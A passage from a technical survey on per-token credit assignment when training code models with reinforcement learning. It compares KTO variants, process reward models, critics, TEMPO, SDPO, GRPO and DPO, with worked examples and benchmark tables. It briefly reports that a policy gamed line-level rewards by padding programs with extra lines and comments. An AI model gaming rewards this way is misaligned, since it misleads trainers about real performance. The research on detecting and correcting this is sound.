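The training loss builds on KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each program. Let $r_i$ be the sum of the log-ratios $\rho_t$ over the tokens of function $i$, and let $b$ be KTO's baseline for how far the policy has moved. The function's value is

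$$v_i = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta(r_i - b)\big) & \text{if the function passes its tests,}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(b - r_i)\big) & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

The value $v$ for the whole program has the same form, with the program's total log-ratio, its own baseline and its own test result. For one program with $n$ functions, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - v) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}(1 - v_i),$$

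where the sum covers the functions that have usable tests. The constant $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments. If fewer than two functions have usable tests, the method uses only the first term, since testing a single function mostly repeats the result for the whole program.

At the start of training, all log-ratios and baselines are zero and the slope of $\sigma$ is 1/4. For a program with three tested functions, one of them faulty, the loss then pushes each token's log-probability as follows.

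| Result of the whole program | Push on tokens of the correct functions | Push on tokens of the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | $+\beta/3$ | $+\beta/6$ |
| Fail | $-\beta/6$ | $-\beta/3$ |

The function tests therefore change how strongly training adjusts a function's probability, but not the direction of the adjustment. When a program fails, training still makes its correct functions less probable, but half as strongly as the faulty one. This ratio can change later in training, because each term weakens as its log-ratio moves further from the baseline.

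Removing the first term would stop the penalty on correct functions, but correct functions can still fail to work together, and removing the term made the results worse. With only the function tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct solved 15 problems on BigCodeBench-Hard, four fewer than with the combined loss. It also solved fewer problems on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench.

### Are the blamed functions the right ones?

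To find out, Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs in which some functions had passed their tests and others had failed. They replaced the failing functions with those from the reference solution and reran the original tests.

| Functions replaced | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Those that failed their tests | 74.9% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 32.9% |
| The same number that had passed their tests | 1.2% |

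This is strong evidence that the function tests find real faults. Replacing functions that had passed almost never helped, so the effect does not come just from inserting more correct code. The repair rate was higher, at 78.6%, for programs that had run and given a wrong answer.

However, the choice was often between only a few functions. The training programs with function labels had 2.7 tested functions on average, so a random choice would often find the faulty one. Step-KTODer also does not locate the fault within a function, because all of a function's tokens share one label. This is fairly precise for `can_follow`, but if the fault were in the longer `lis` function, most of the program would be labelled faulty. Such broad labels do help when the fault is a missing line, since the label for a faulty `median` function includes its premature `return`.

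The tests seem fairly reliable. They caught 92.6% of the 27,958 small faults, such as reversed comparisons, that the researchers planted in the reference functions. About 83% of the functions suitable for testing had at least one usable test.

Having a model predict the test results was much less reliable. GPT-5.4 mini read each function and its tests and judged whether it would pass. It correctly identified 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Training on its labels reduced the number of BigCodeBench-Hard problems the 3B model solved from 19 to 14, below the 17 solved with plain KTO.

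A stronger judge might do better. This one had to work out the results by reading the code. EGCA also relies on a model's judgement, but it gives its debugger values from an actual run and a correct program for comparison. *FunPRM* (2026) also treats functions as steps, but scores them with a trained model instead of separate tests.

### Passing programs with a faulty function

A program can pass all its tests even though one of its functions fails. Suppose `can_follow` still uses `>=`, but `lis` adds `(a[i] != a[j])` instead of 1, as in the second repair discussed earlier. The program always gives the right answer, but `can_follow` does not match its description. Step-KTODer labels that function as faulty and reinforces it less than the rest of the program.

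In other cases, the full program's tests miss a bug. Nechnech and colleagues describe a scheduling program that should return the larger of two numbers, one of which is the number of tasks. One function leaves out the number of tasks, so it sometimes returns too small a result. The program passes the dataset's tests even though this function fails its own tests.

The training data for the 3B model contained 1,397 conflicts of this kind. Without them, the model solved two fewer problems on BigCodeBench-Hard, the same number as with KTO. These conflicts seem important because they contain information that the program's own label does not.

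The opposite conflict also occurs. In one program about matching pairs of shoes, every function passed its tests, but the main function was tested only on an empty list, and the program failed on real inputs. The label for the whole program was right, which is another reason to keep it in the loss.

### A gain of one to three problems

Nechnech and colleagues report the largest improvements on the two hardest benchmarks. The table shows their scores as the number of problems solved, assuming LiveCodeBench had 268 problems.

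| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard, KTO | BigCodeBench-Hard, Step-KTODer | LiveCodeBench, KTO | LiveCodeBench, Step-KTODer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 9 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 17 | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 18 | 19 | 34 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23 | 24 | 37 | 38 |

Step-KTODer is ahead in all eight comparisons, but never by more than three problems. The reported relative gain of 11.5% for the smallest model on BigCodeBench-Hard comes from solving one more problem. Step-KTODer also generally did better than Target-DPO, which had mixed results in this rerun.

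The result for the 3B model is more convincing because it held across three training runs with different random seeds. Step-KTODer beat KTO in every run on BigCodeBench-Hard and LiveCodeBench, by an average of about two and four problems respectively. On the other five benchmarks, average scores differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The method also favours easier training problems. It needs solutions that divide naturally into functions. This requirement excluded the hardest categories of both source datasets. In TACO, one of these datasets, only 44% of the rewritten solutions to suitable problems passed the original tests. Preparing the data for the 3B model took about 78 hours of GPU time, although other models can reuse the divided solutions and their tests.

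### Why test suites are easier to divide

Credit assignment is easier when the model writes tests instead of programs. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) train models to write short test suites that catch many faults. They plant small faults, such as a changed operator, in a correct function and count the faulty versions that fail at least one test.

Each test gets credit for the faults it is the first to catch. In the paper's example, three tests catch 40, 2 and 0 new faults out of 100, which add up to the 42 faults caught by the whole suite. A program's pass/fail grade can't be divided into independent parts in this way.

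Ockhamareto turns the three numbers into shares of 0.40, 0.02 and 0, subtracts their average of 0.14, and halves the results. It adds these to the suite's overall advantage, so every token of the first test receives an extra +0.13, while tokens of the other two receive −0.06 and −0.07. A test that fails on the correct function gets a penalty instead of credit.

The credit still depends on the order of the tests. If the second test caught the same 40 faults as the first, it would receive no credit, but it would have received credit for all 40 if it had come first. The Shapley value would divide the credit for each fault equally among the tests that catch it. Giving all the credit to the first test that catches a fault discourages repetition, which suits a method designed to produce short suites.

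With this credit, a four-billion-parameter model caught 49.9% of the planted faults in a benchmark of 2,126 functions, using an average of 2.6 tests per function. Without it, the model caught 41.2% and used 3.1 tests. Huang and colleagues could match the text of each test to its tokens for only 67.8% of the suites in training, and used ordinary GRPO for the rest. They chose each version's checkpoint by its score on this benchmark, so both detection rates are probably somewhat high.

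With the credit, the model found more faults, but a larger share of its tests would reject a correct program. On the correct function, 68.8% of its tests passed, compared with 77.1% without the credit.

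## Can one estimate how each token changes the chance of passing?

One can measure a token's effect directly by cutting the program off just before and just after the token, having the model complete it many times from each point, and comparing the pass rates. Doing this for every token of a short program takes thousands of completions, so researchers have looked for estimates that need less computation. These have raised scores on code by up to about eight percentage points, though often by only one or two. Any estimate based on completions depends on how well the current model recovers from mistakes, so it becomes outdated as the model learns.

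### Finishing one program many times

In the failing `lis`, the first of the two policies described earlier rarely recovers after writing `>=`. If it finishes the program 20 times from just before the operator and 14 of the results pass, its estimated chance of passing from there is 0.70. If 2 of 20 pass when it continues from just after `>=`, the estimate falls to 0.10. The estimated advantage of `>=` is therefore −0.60.

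If the true chance is $p$, an estimate from $K$ completions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

The standard error is 0.10 for the first estimate, 0.07 for the second and 0.12 for the difference. Twenty completions are therefore enough to show that `>=` is a serious mistake. They are less reliable for the `1` in the next line, which lowers the chance of passing from 0.10 to 0. About 12% of the time, all 20 completions from before the `1` would fail, and the token would seem to have no effect.

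Sampling error can also make harmless tokens seem to matter. When the true chance of passing stays at 0.70, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.14, so about one harmless token in twenty would seem to change the chance by 0.28 or more. For a real change of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, 672 completions are needed at each point.

The table shows the computation needed for a 200-token program with 20 lines of equal length, assuming each completion is as long as the part it replaces.

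| Where to measure | Completions at each point | Total completions | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every token | 20 | 4,000 | 402,000 |
| Before every token | 672 | 134,400 | 13.5 million |
| Before every line | 9 | 180 | 18,900 |

Even the first option requires generating about 2,000 times as many tokens as the program contains and running every completion through the tests. Zhang and colleagues' continuation test for Focused-DPO needed less computation because it measured only the point after the differing middle.

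The last row uses the settings from *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which applied this kind of measurement to maths. *VinePPO* replaced PPO's learned estimates with estimates from nine completions at each reasoning step, and gave every token in a step the same advantage. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's for a model with seven billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But the updates were more effective, so the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in a third.

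Nine completions give only a rough estimate for any one step, with a standard error of up to 0.17. Training can tolerate this because the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors average out over many answers. Someone looking for the bug in a single program can't average them out this way. More accurate estimates still helped in training, and the smaller model improved when Kazemnejad and colleagues went from one completion to three and then nine.

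### Training a critic to predict the result

A critic is a network that reads an unfinished program and predicts its final reward. One pass through a finished program gives a prediction at every token, with no extra completions. Two early systems for code, CodeRL (2022) and PPOCoder (2023), used critics in this way. CodeRL combined its critic with graded penalties for different kinds of failure, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026). PPOCoder, which trained with PPO, also rewarded programs for resembling a reference solution in their syntax tree and data flow. This reward gives a model some feedback before it can pass any tests, but it favours one way of solving the problem, as EGCA's structural constraints do.

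A critic learns from finished programs. If a program fails, the target is 0 at every token, even those where the policy still had a good chance of passing. With enough programs, the critic should learn the average result after each partial program, which is the chance of passing from that point. But long partial programs rarely occur twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well this works in maths, using the average result of 256 completions from each step as the true value. The critic's predictions came within 0.05 of that value for at most 65% of steps, compared with 70–90% for estimates from new completions. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value, which it did little more often than chance for most of training.

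The same critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in results. Its estimates apparently showed which answers were likely to succeed but not which step changed an answer's chances, and credit assignment requires the latter.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same pattern with 128 to 256 completions at each point. The true chance often changed sharply within an answer while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of their explanation is a property of the squared error. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$, $\bar v$ the average prediction over the answer and $R$ its result, then

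$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R-v_t)^2 = T\,(R-\bar v)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar v-v_t)^2.$$

The last term penalises any change in the prediction during the answer. In the failing `lis`, the correct predictions fall from 0.70 to 0.10 and then to 0, and this term penalises both drops. The correct predictions still give the lowest average error over an unlimited number of programs, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the predictions are flat. They are also flat because neighbouring tokens follow almost identical text, so training on all of them repeats similar updates and makes their predictions more alike.

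Their remedy is to train the critic at only three or four widely spaced points in each answer. This raised the average score over seven maths benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6% with a four-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% with an eight-billion-parameter model. The critic's error fell by 11% to 36%, but this was measured at three points where it was trained, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller.

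These measurements all come from maths. Code may be at least as hard for a critic, because `>` and `>=` have similar representations in a network but very different effects. The evidence on code is less direct and comes from attempts to give critics better training data.

### Scoring a program line by line

A process reward model scores an unfinished answer after each step. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained one for lines of code. They labelled the lines of a failing program by binary search. The policy writes up to 20 completions from the middle of the program. If any passes, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. A program of 20 lines needs at most 100 completions.

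For the failing `lis`, the search starts after the fourth of its seven lines, `for j in range(i):`, where some completion will almost certainly pass. It then tries the sixth line, which contains the `1`, and every completion fails. Finally, it tries the fifth line, which contains `>=`. The first policy passes only 10% of the time from there, but the chance that at least one of 20 completions passes is 88%. The search will therefore most likely count the line with `>=` as correct and the last two lines as incorrect.

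The labels show where the program became nearly impossible to complete correctly, so they miss most of the drop in its chance of passing caused by `>=`. They also mark the final line as bad, although it contains no mistake.

During PPO, Dai and colleagues used the trained model to give an extra reward at the end of each line and to initialise the critic. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-7B and for Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size.

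| Use of the line scores | Qwen, HumanEval | Qwen, MBPP | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Doubao, HumanEval | Doubao, MBPP | Doubao, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Critic's starting point | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Extra reward | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

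Using both improved every score. On this version of LiveCodeBench, which had 612 problems, the gains amount to about 16 more problems solved for Qwen and 10 for Doubao. A better starting point for the critic helped in five of the six comparisons, which suggests that ordinary critics for code could also be improved.

The benefit depended heavily on which labels Dai and colleagues kept. When they trained the process reward model on all the labels, Doubao scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, lower than with no line scores. It reached the 29.8% in the table when they kept only the labels from programs that failed but had an opening from which some completion passed. Because they compared these choices on LiveCodeBench itself, that score is probably a little too high.

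The policy also learned to exploit the rewards. It could collect more of them by writing more lines, so Dai and colleagues divided each reward by the number of lines. It could still gain reward by writing comments, which are easier to get right than code, so they gave comments a neutral label. Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based shaping, which here would reward the change in score from one line to the next, would have removed the incentive to add unnecessary lines, because lines that left the score the same would have earned nothing.

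Other researchers have changed how they define or label a step. *PRL-Coder*, included in a survey by Masud and colleagues, gets its labels by altering and rewriting lines and checking the results. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) calls for better ways to make these alterations. These labels reflect how an edit affects an existing program, which may differ from the policy's chance of recovering.

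*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores the steps of a written plan instead of lines of code. It generates several programs from each step and labels the step with the average share of tests they pass. In the paper's illustration, three programs pass 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, so the step gets 0.21. Unlike Dai and colleagues' labels, these averages distinguish a step that usually works from one that rarely does.

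A model trained on the plans alone, with simple right-or-wrong labels, was no better than random at choosing between candidate solutions. It became useful when it also received the finished code and its execution results. But *FunPRM* points out that CodePRM can't score an unfinished program, because such a program has no execution results. CodePRM is meant to find and rewrite weak steps while solving a problem, not to train the policy.

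FunPRM scores unfinished programs one function at a time. It treats the labels obtained by repeatedly completing a program as noisy, and adjusts them so that a model trained on them better predicts the results of finished programs. When used to choose among eight programs per problem written by OpenAI's o4-mini, it picked a correct program for 80.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 79.4% for a model that scored only whole programs, a difference of two problems out of 131.

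*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) found that scores for whole programs guided a model's reasoning better than scores for lines, and attributed this to how little information an incomplete solution contains. Finer scores help only if they are accurate enough, and a wrong score for a line can do more harm than no score.

### Reusing samples that share an opening

GRPO already samples several programs for each prompt, and some of them begin with the same tokens. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this overlap to estimate chances of passing without generating more programs. Their method, TEMPO, arranges the samples in a tree that branches wherever two samples first differ. It estimates the value of each opening as the average reward of the samples that begin with it.

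Suppose the policy writes eight versions of `lis` that are identical up to the operator. Six continue with `>`, and five of those pass. The other two continue with `>=`, and both fail. The value, which is the fraction of programs that pass, is 5/8 (0.625) before the operator, 5/6 (0.833) after `>` and 0 after `>=`. TEMPO adds the change in value at each token to the program's GRPO advantage.

| Token | GRPO advantage | Change in value | TEMPO advantage |
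|---|---|---|---|
| `>` in a passing program | +0.375 | +0.208 | +0.583 |
| `>=` in a failing program | −0.625 | −0.625 | −1.250 |
| `for` in a failing program | −0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |

Both methods then divide these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. TEMPO penalises `>=` twice as much as the rest of the failing program, but the correct tokens still receive the full GRPO penalty.

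The estimate works best when samples share long openings and then differ in something important, but programs often differ early in something trivial, such as a comment or a variable name. If the eight versions began with eight different comments, each would form its own branch, and the value after the first differing word would be that program's own result. That word would therefore get all the extra credit or blame.

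Tran and colleagues found that TEMPO scored 91.0% on the MATH benchmark with Qwen3-4B, compared with 87.6% for GRPO and 87.4% for PPO. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 79.2%, compared with 76.1% for GRPO. Code has the same kind of pass/fail reward, but these results don't show how often sampled programs branch at useful points.

### Spreading one score over the edited lines

A model that repairs an existing program writes a patch, which lists the lines to delete and add. This limits the search to the edited lines. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BoostAPR*, train one model to score the whole patch and another to score each block of edited lines. If block $\ell$ has score $s_\ell$, its share of the patch's reward is

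$$w_\ell=\frac{\exp(s_\ell/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is 0.5 and the sum runs over all the blocks. The tokens in a block split its share equally.

The block scores come from error reports, so they do not estimate the chance of passing. Every block in a passing patch counts as good, while blocks in a failing patch count as bad if they are in the chain of function calls leading to the failure. This direct method produced 62% of the labels for failing patches. Another 27% relied on a rougher match to whole functions, and for the remaining 11% every block received the same label.

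BoostAPR's main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and two collections of real bugs, SWE-bench Verified in Python and Defects4J in Java. Trained with only the patch score, the model fixed 38.3% of the 500 Python bugs, up from 23.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Adding the block scores raised this to 40.7%, or 12 more bugs. On the 835 Java bugs, adding the block scores raised the share fixed from 19.2% to 24.8%, or 47 more bugs. The Python gain was stable over three training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points.

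The quality of the labels seems to matter. Human reviewers agreed with 82% of the labels taken directly from error reports and 64% of those from the rougher match. The gain was 3.6 percentage points on bugs similar to those labelled from error reports and 1.1 on bugs similar to those labelled by the rougher match. Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens gave 37.6% on the Python bugs, slightly less than using no block scores, so dividing the reward more finely did not help by itself.

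If a patch's score is negative, the formula would give the largest penalties to the blocks that look most helpful, because those blocks get the largest shares of the score. Patches get credit in training for applying and for each test they pass, so most scores are probably positive and this problem may be rare.

### Showing the model its own error message

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model judge its own tokens after it has learned what went wrong. Their method, SDPO, first samples a program and runs it. It then gives the same model the original problem together with the error message or failed test, and a passing program from the same group if there is one. The model doesn't write a new answer. SDPO computes the probability that the informed model gives to each token of the original program, and compares it with the probability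 the model gave before. If $f$ is the feedback, the advantage of a token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Tokens that become more probable with the feedback get a positive advantage, and tokens that become less probable get a negative one. SDPO computes the advantage for the 100 most probable tokens at each position, so it can also favour a token the model didn't write. Calculating these probabilities is much faster than generating new programs.

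An idealised case shows how this relates to the chance of passing. Suppose the feedback only told the model that its program was going to pass, and the model adjusted its probabilities perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the advantage of a token would then be

$$\log\frac{\Pr_\pi(\text{pass}\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\Pr_\pi(\text{pass}\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This compares the same two chances as the ordinary advantage, but as a ratio. For the first policy, the probability of `>=` would fall from 0.25 to 0.036 and that of `>` would rise from 0.75 to 0.964, giving advantages of −1.95 and +0.25. A real model only approximates these values. It may misread the error or prefer the style of the passing program it has just seen. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting advantages are biased, while GRPO's are not.

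They tested the method on the 131 LiveCodeBench problems published between February and May 2025. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO, which solved about ten more problems than GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs. The researchers apparently trained the models on these same problems using half of the tests, then scored them on the full set of tests. The results therefore show how quickly each method learns a set of problems more than how well it prepares a model for new ones.

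The feedback in SDPO helps even without assigning credit to individual tokens. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each program, so that every token in it had the same advantage, SDPO still beat GRPO. Giving each token its own advantage worked better, and the version that considered 100 alternatives at each position worked best.

They also varied the feedback. After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9% when it received only the output of the failed run, 42.6% with only a passing program, and 48.3% with both. Adding its original attempt to the prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because the informed model then tended to repeat that attempt.

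SDPO needs a model that can learn from the feedback in its prompt. Its lead over GRPO was small with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, SDPO can work even when the model can't yet solve the problem with that feedback. On most of the hardest problems, the model given feedback never wrote a correct program at the start, yet training on its predictions eventually led to solutions. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for simply sampling that many programs.

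*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses a related method, in which the model learns to revise its own answers. Its token rewards were concentrated on a few tokens in wrong answers and spread more evenly in correct ones. This pattern would be expected if the model had found the mistakes, but it doesn't prove that those are the right tokens. In the EGCA experiments, concentrating the update on a random block hardly helped.

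Comparing probabilities token by token can also miss an early cause of failure. An informed model may give `>=` a high probability, since the next line can still correct for it, and give a low probability only to the `1` that the policy writes later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proposes a training objective that also attributes such later disagreements to the tokens that led to them. Here, it would penalise `>=` as well, for making the mistaken `1` more likely.

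### Why the estimates go out of date

The chance of passing depends on the policy that will finish the program, as the two policies for `lis` showed. If training turned the first policy into the second, a process reward model trained on the first would still penalise `>=`, and the policy could lose a valid way of writing the function.

Researchers can keep the estimates current by measuring them again, which takes a lot of computation, or by continuing to train the critic, whose target then changes as the policy changes. Dai and colleagues made their labels with four versions of the policy, saved at different stages of an earlier training run. This covers a wider range of programs, but it mixes four different chances of recovering, none of which exactly matches that of the policy later trained on the scores. Masud and colleagues similarly warn that learned scores may drift as models change.

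The problem is milder in SDPO, because the informed model always reads the policy's latest programs. Training on judgements from a frozen copy of the starting model gave a best score of 48.8%, compared with 49.3% and 50.6% for two kinds of slowly updated copy. Using the current model gave only 36.1%, and training eventually became unstable. The most recent estimates are not always the best, because a model that learns from its own judgements can reinforce its own errors.

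The difficulty is greater for DPO on a fixed dataset. Measuring every token's advantage once, to use as token weights, would take a lot of compute, and the weights would describe the policy as it was before the first update. As the policy changed, the programs in the dataset would also become less typical of what it writes.

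## How much does the missing information limit training?

Training may not require each token's advantage. If every program is sampled fresh from the current policy, giving all its tokens the same score produces the correct update on average, because the errors cancel over many programs. Training then needs extra samples to make up for the missing information, and longer outputs require more of them. Developers have trained strong coding models with one score per run, but experiments with coding agents suggest that assigning credit to smaller parts of a run can still help when runs are long and expensive.

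### Why one score for every token is right on average

Suppose training aims to raise the policy's chance of passing, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, where $R$ is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, which is the direction that makes this token more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, state the standard result on which this kind of training rests, the policy-gradient identity:

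$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R-b)\,g_t\right].$$

The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled program. Every token gets the same score, $R-b$.

Two steps show that this matches exact credit on average. Take one position and hold the text before it fixed. Averaging over everything the policy might write after token $y_t$ turns $R$ into $Q^\pi$, the chance of passing once that token is in place. Next, adding the same number $c$ to the score of every possible token changes nothing, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

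$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = 0.$$

We can therefore replace $b$ with $V^\pi$, the chance of passing before the token, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^\pi - V^\pi)\,g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A^\pi g_t\big].$$

In the `lis` example, the first policy passes 70% of the time. With a baseline of 0.70, every token of a passing program scores +0.30 and every token of a failing one scores −0.70.

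| Token | Programs with this token that pass | Average score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` in the opening | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| `>` | 90% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| `>=` | 10% | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Penalising the correct last line of a failing program does not change its logit on average. Once the policy has written `>=` and then `1`, the program fails whether the policy next writes `max` or the alternative, `best[-1]`. Both therefore score −0.70, and the advantage of `max` is zero. Suppose the policy writes `max` 80% of the time at this point. Each time it does, the penalty lowers the logit of `max` by 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 units. In the other 20% of cases, the penalty on `best[-1]` raises the logit of `max` by 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 units. The average change is 0.80 × (−0.14) + 0.20 × 0.56 = −0.112 + 0.112 = 0.

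### How the noise grows with length

The cancellation is exact only on average. We can see how many programs the cancellation takes by considering a program of $T$ tokens in which the policy chooses between two equally likely options at each position. Each position has its own logit, and one choice alone determines whether the program passes.

With a baseline of 1/2, the update for one program always moves the decisive logit by 1/4 in the right direction. It moves each of the other logits by 1/4 in a random direction. After averaging over $N$ programs, the decisive logit still moves by 1/4, while the combined size of the random movements is about

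$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{N}}.$$

The noise falls to the size of the signal when $N = T-1$, which takes 199 samples for an output of 200 such tokens and 19,999 for one of 20,000. If the policy makes the right decisive choice with probability $p$, the required number of samples is $(T-1)/\big(4p(1-p)\big)$, which is about 25 times as large at a pass rate of 1% as at 50%.

This model exaggerates the problem, because a language model is nearly certain of most tokens. About 250 tokens with a probability of 99.9% contribute as much noise as one choice between two equally likely tokens. The relevant length is therefore closer to the number of uncertain choices than to the number of tokens. But a network uses the same parameters at every position, so random changes at irrelevant tokens can disturb its predictions at important ones.

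Exact token credit would remove all the noise from irrelevant tokens. The benefit in this setting is that training needs fewer samples to reach the same result, which is consistent with SDPO matching GRPO's final score with a quarter as many programs. Inexact credit carries a risk that uniform credit doesn't, because if a method regularly penalises the wrong line, averaging over more samples won't remove the error.

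### Where GRPO departs from the proof

GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline. This average includes the program's own reward, so the baseline depends on the sample. The dependence is harmless because it only scales the average update, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight, without changing its direction.

The other changes matter more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With pass/fail rewards, this changes how much each problem counts but not the direction of the average update for any one problem. The standard deviation is 0.33 if one program in eight passes and 0.50 if four do. Dividing by it makes the harder problem's weight, relative to the other's, about one and a half times what it is in the proof.

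Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble when the reward also includes a small term for something like length. If all eight programs pass and their rewards differ by only 0.01, the division turns these differences into advantages of ordinary size. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a model for a code editor, gives this as the reason for leaving the division out.

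Cursor also removes the step in GRPO that divides each answer's loss by its length. With that step, each token in a failing 2,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 200-token answer, so a model can reduce the per-token penalty for failing by writing longer answers.

Clipping stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the program. With a limit of 20%, a token in a passing program gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely, and one in a failing program gets none once it has become 20% less likely. Clipping doesn't affect the first update after sampling, but if training reuses the same programs, it removes some pushes and not others, so they no longer cancel exactly. The proof also requires samples from the current policy, which the reused programs no longer are. Cursor never trains on the same prompt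 twice, but its model can change during a long run, so Cursor sends new parameters as quickly as possible to the machines that generate the runs.

### Why fixed pairs don't average out

In a fixed dataset, the failing version of `lis` always ends with `max(best)` and never with `best[-1]`. DPO wrongly penalises `max` on every pass through the data, and no example offsets the penalty.

The sampling matters more here than the form of the DPO loss. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of passing, and suppose that each pair consists of one random passing program and one random failing program, both freshly sampled. Then

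$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{pass}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{fail}\big] = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p}.$$

At the start of training, DPO's average update is proportional to the first expression minus the second, so for each problem it points in exactly the direction that raises the chance of passing. This is no longer guaranteed as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the programs, and as the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ starts to weight some pairs more than others. The guarantee never holds for pairs selected because they are nearly identical, since these are not random samples. Such pairs show more clearly where two programs differ, but using them loses the cancellation.

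Training on the model's own samples therefore has a theoretical advantage, which fits the better results Miao and colleagues got with pairs of such samples. For CodeQwen1.5, however, the difference on HumanEval was only three problems.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) describes another weakness of fixed pairs. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 10% and the third 90% therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first, although the preference data doesn't include the third answer. PPO's penalty for leaving the reference model rules this policy out. PPO also samples and scores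 new answers during training, so the scores can show that an unfamiliar program fails.

### DPO and PPO on contest problems

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on programming contests, using Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. For APPS, the table shows pass@5 at three difficulty levels. For CodeContests, a harder collection, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, tried them on the public tests, and submitted ten.

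| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| DPO in repeated rounds | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

PPO received a single reward per program (on APPS, 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise) and still improved every score. This suggests that a pass/fail grade contains enough information to train on. But it doesn't test whether training works when every token gets equal credit, because PPO's critic turned the single reward into a separate advantage for each token.

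DPO first trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs taken from the dataset, not from the model, and after one pass the model wrote many meaningless fragments. Repeated rounds with new samples did better but still scored below supervised fine-tuning. DPO improved code models in several later studies, including CodeDPO, so these poor results probably reflect the data and settings as well as the method. PPO lost its advantage over supervised fine-tuning with the smallest model, scoring 29.4% on introductory problems compared with 30.0%.

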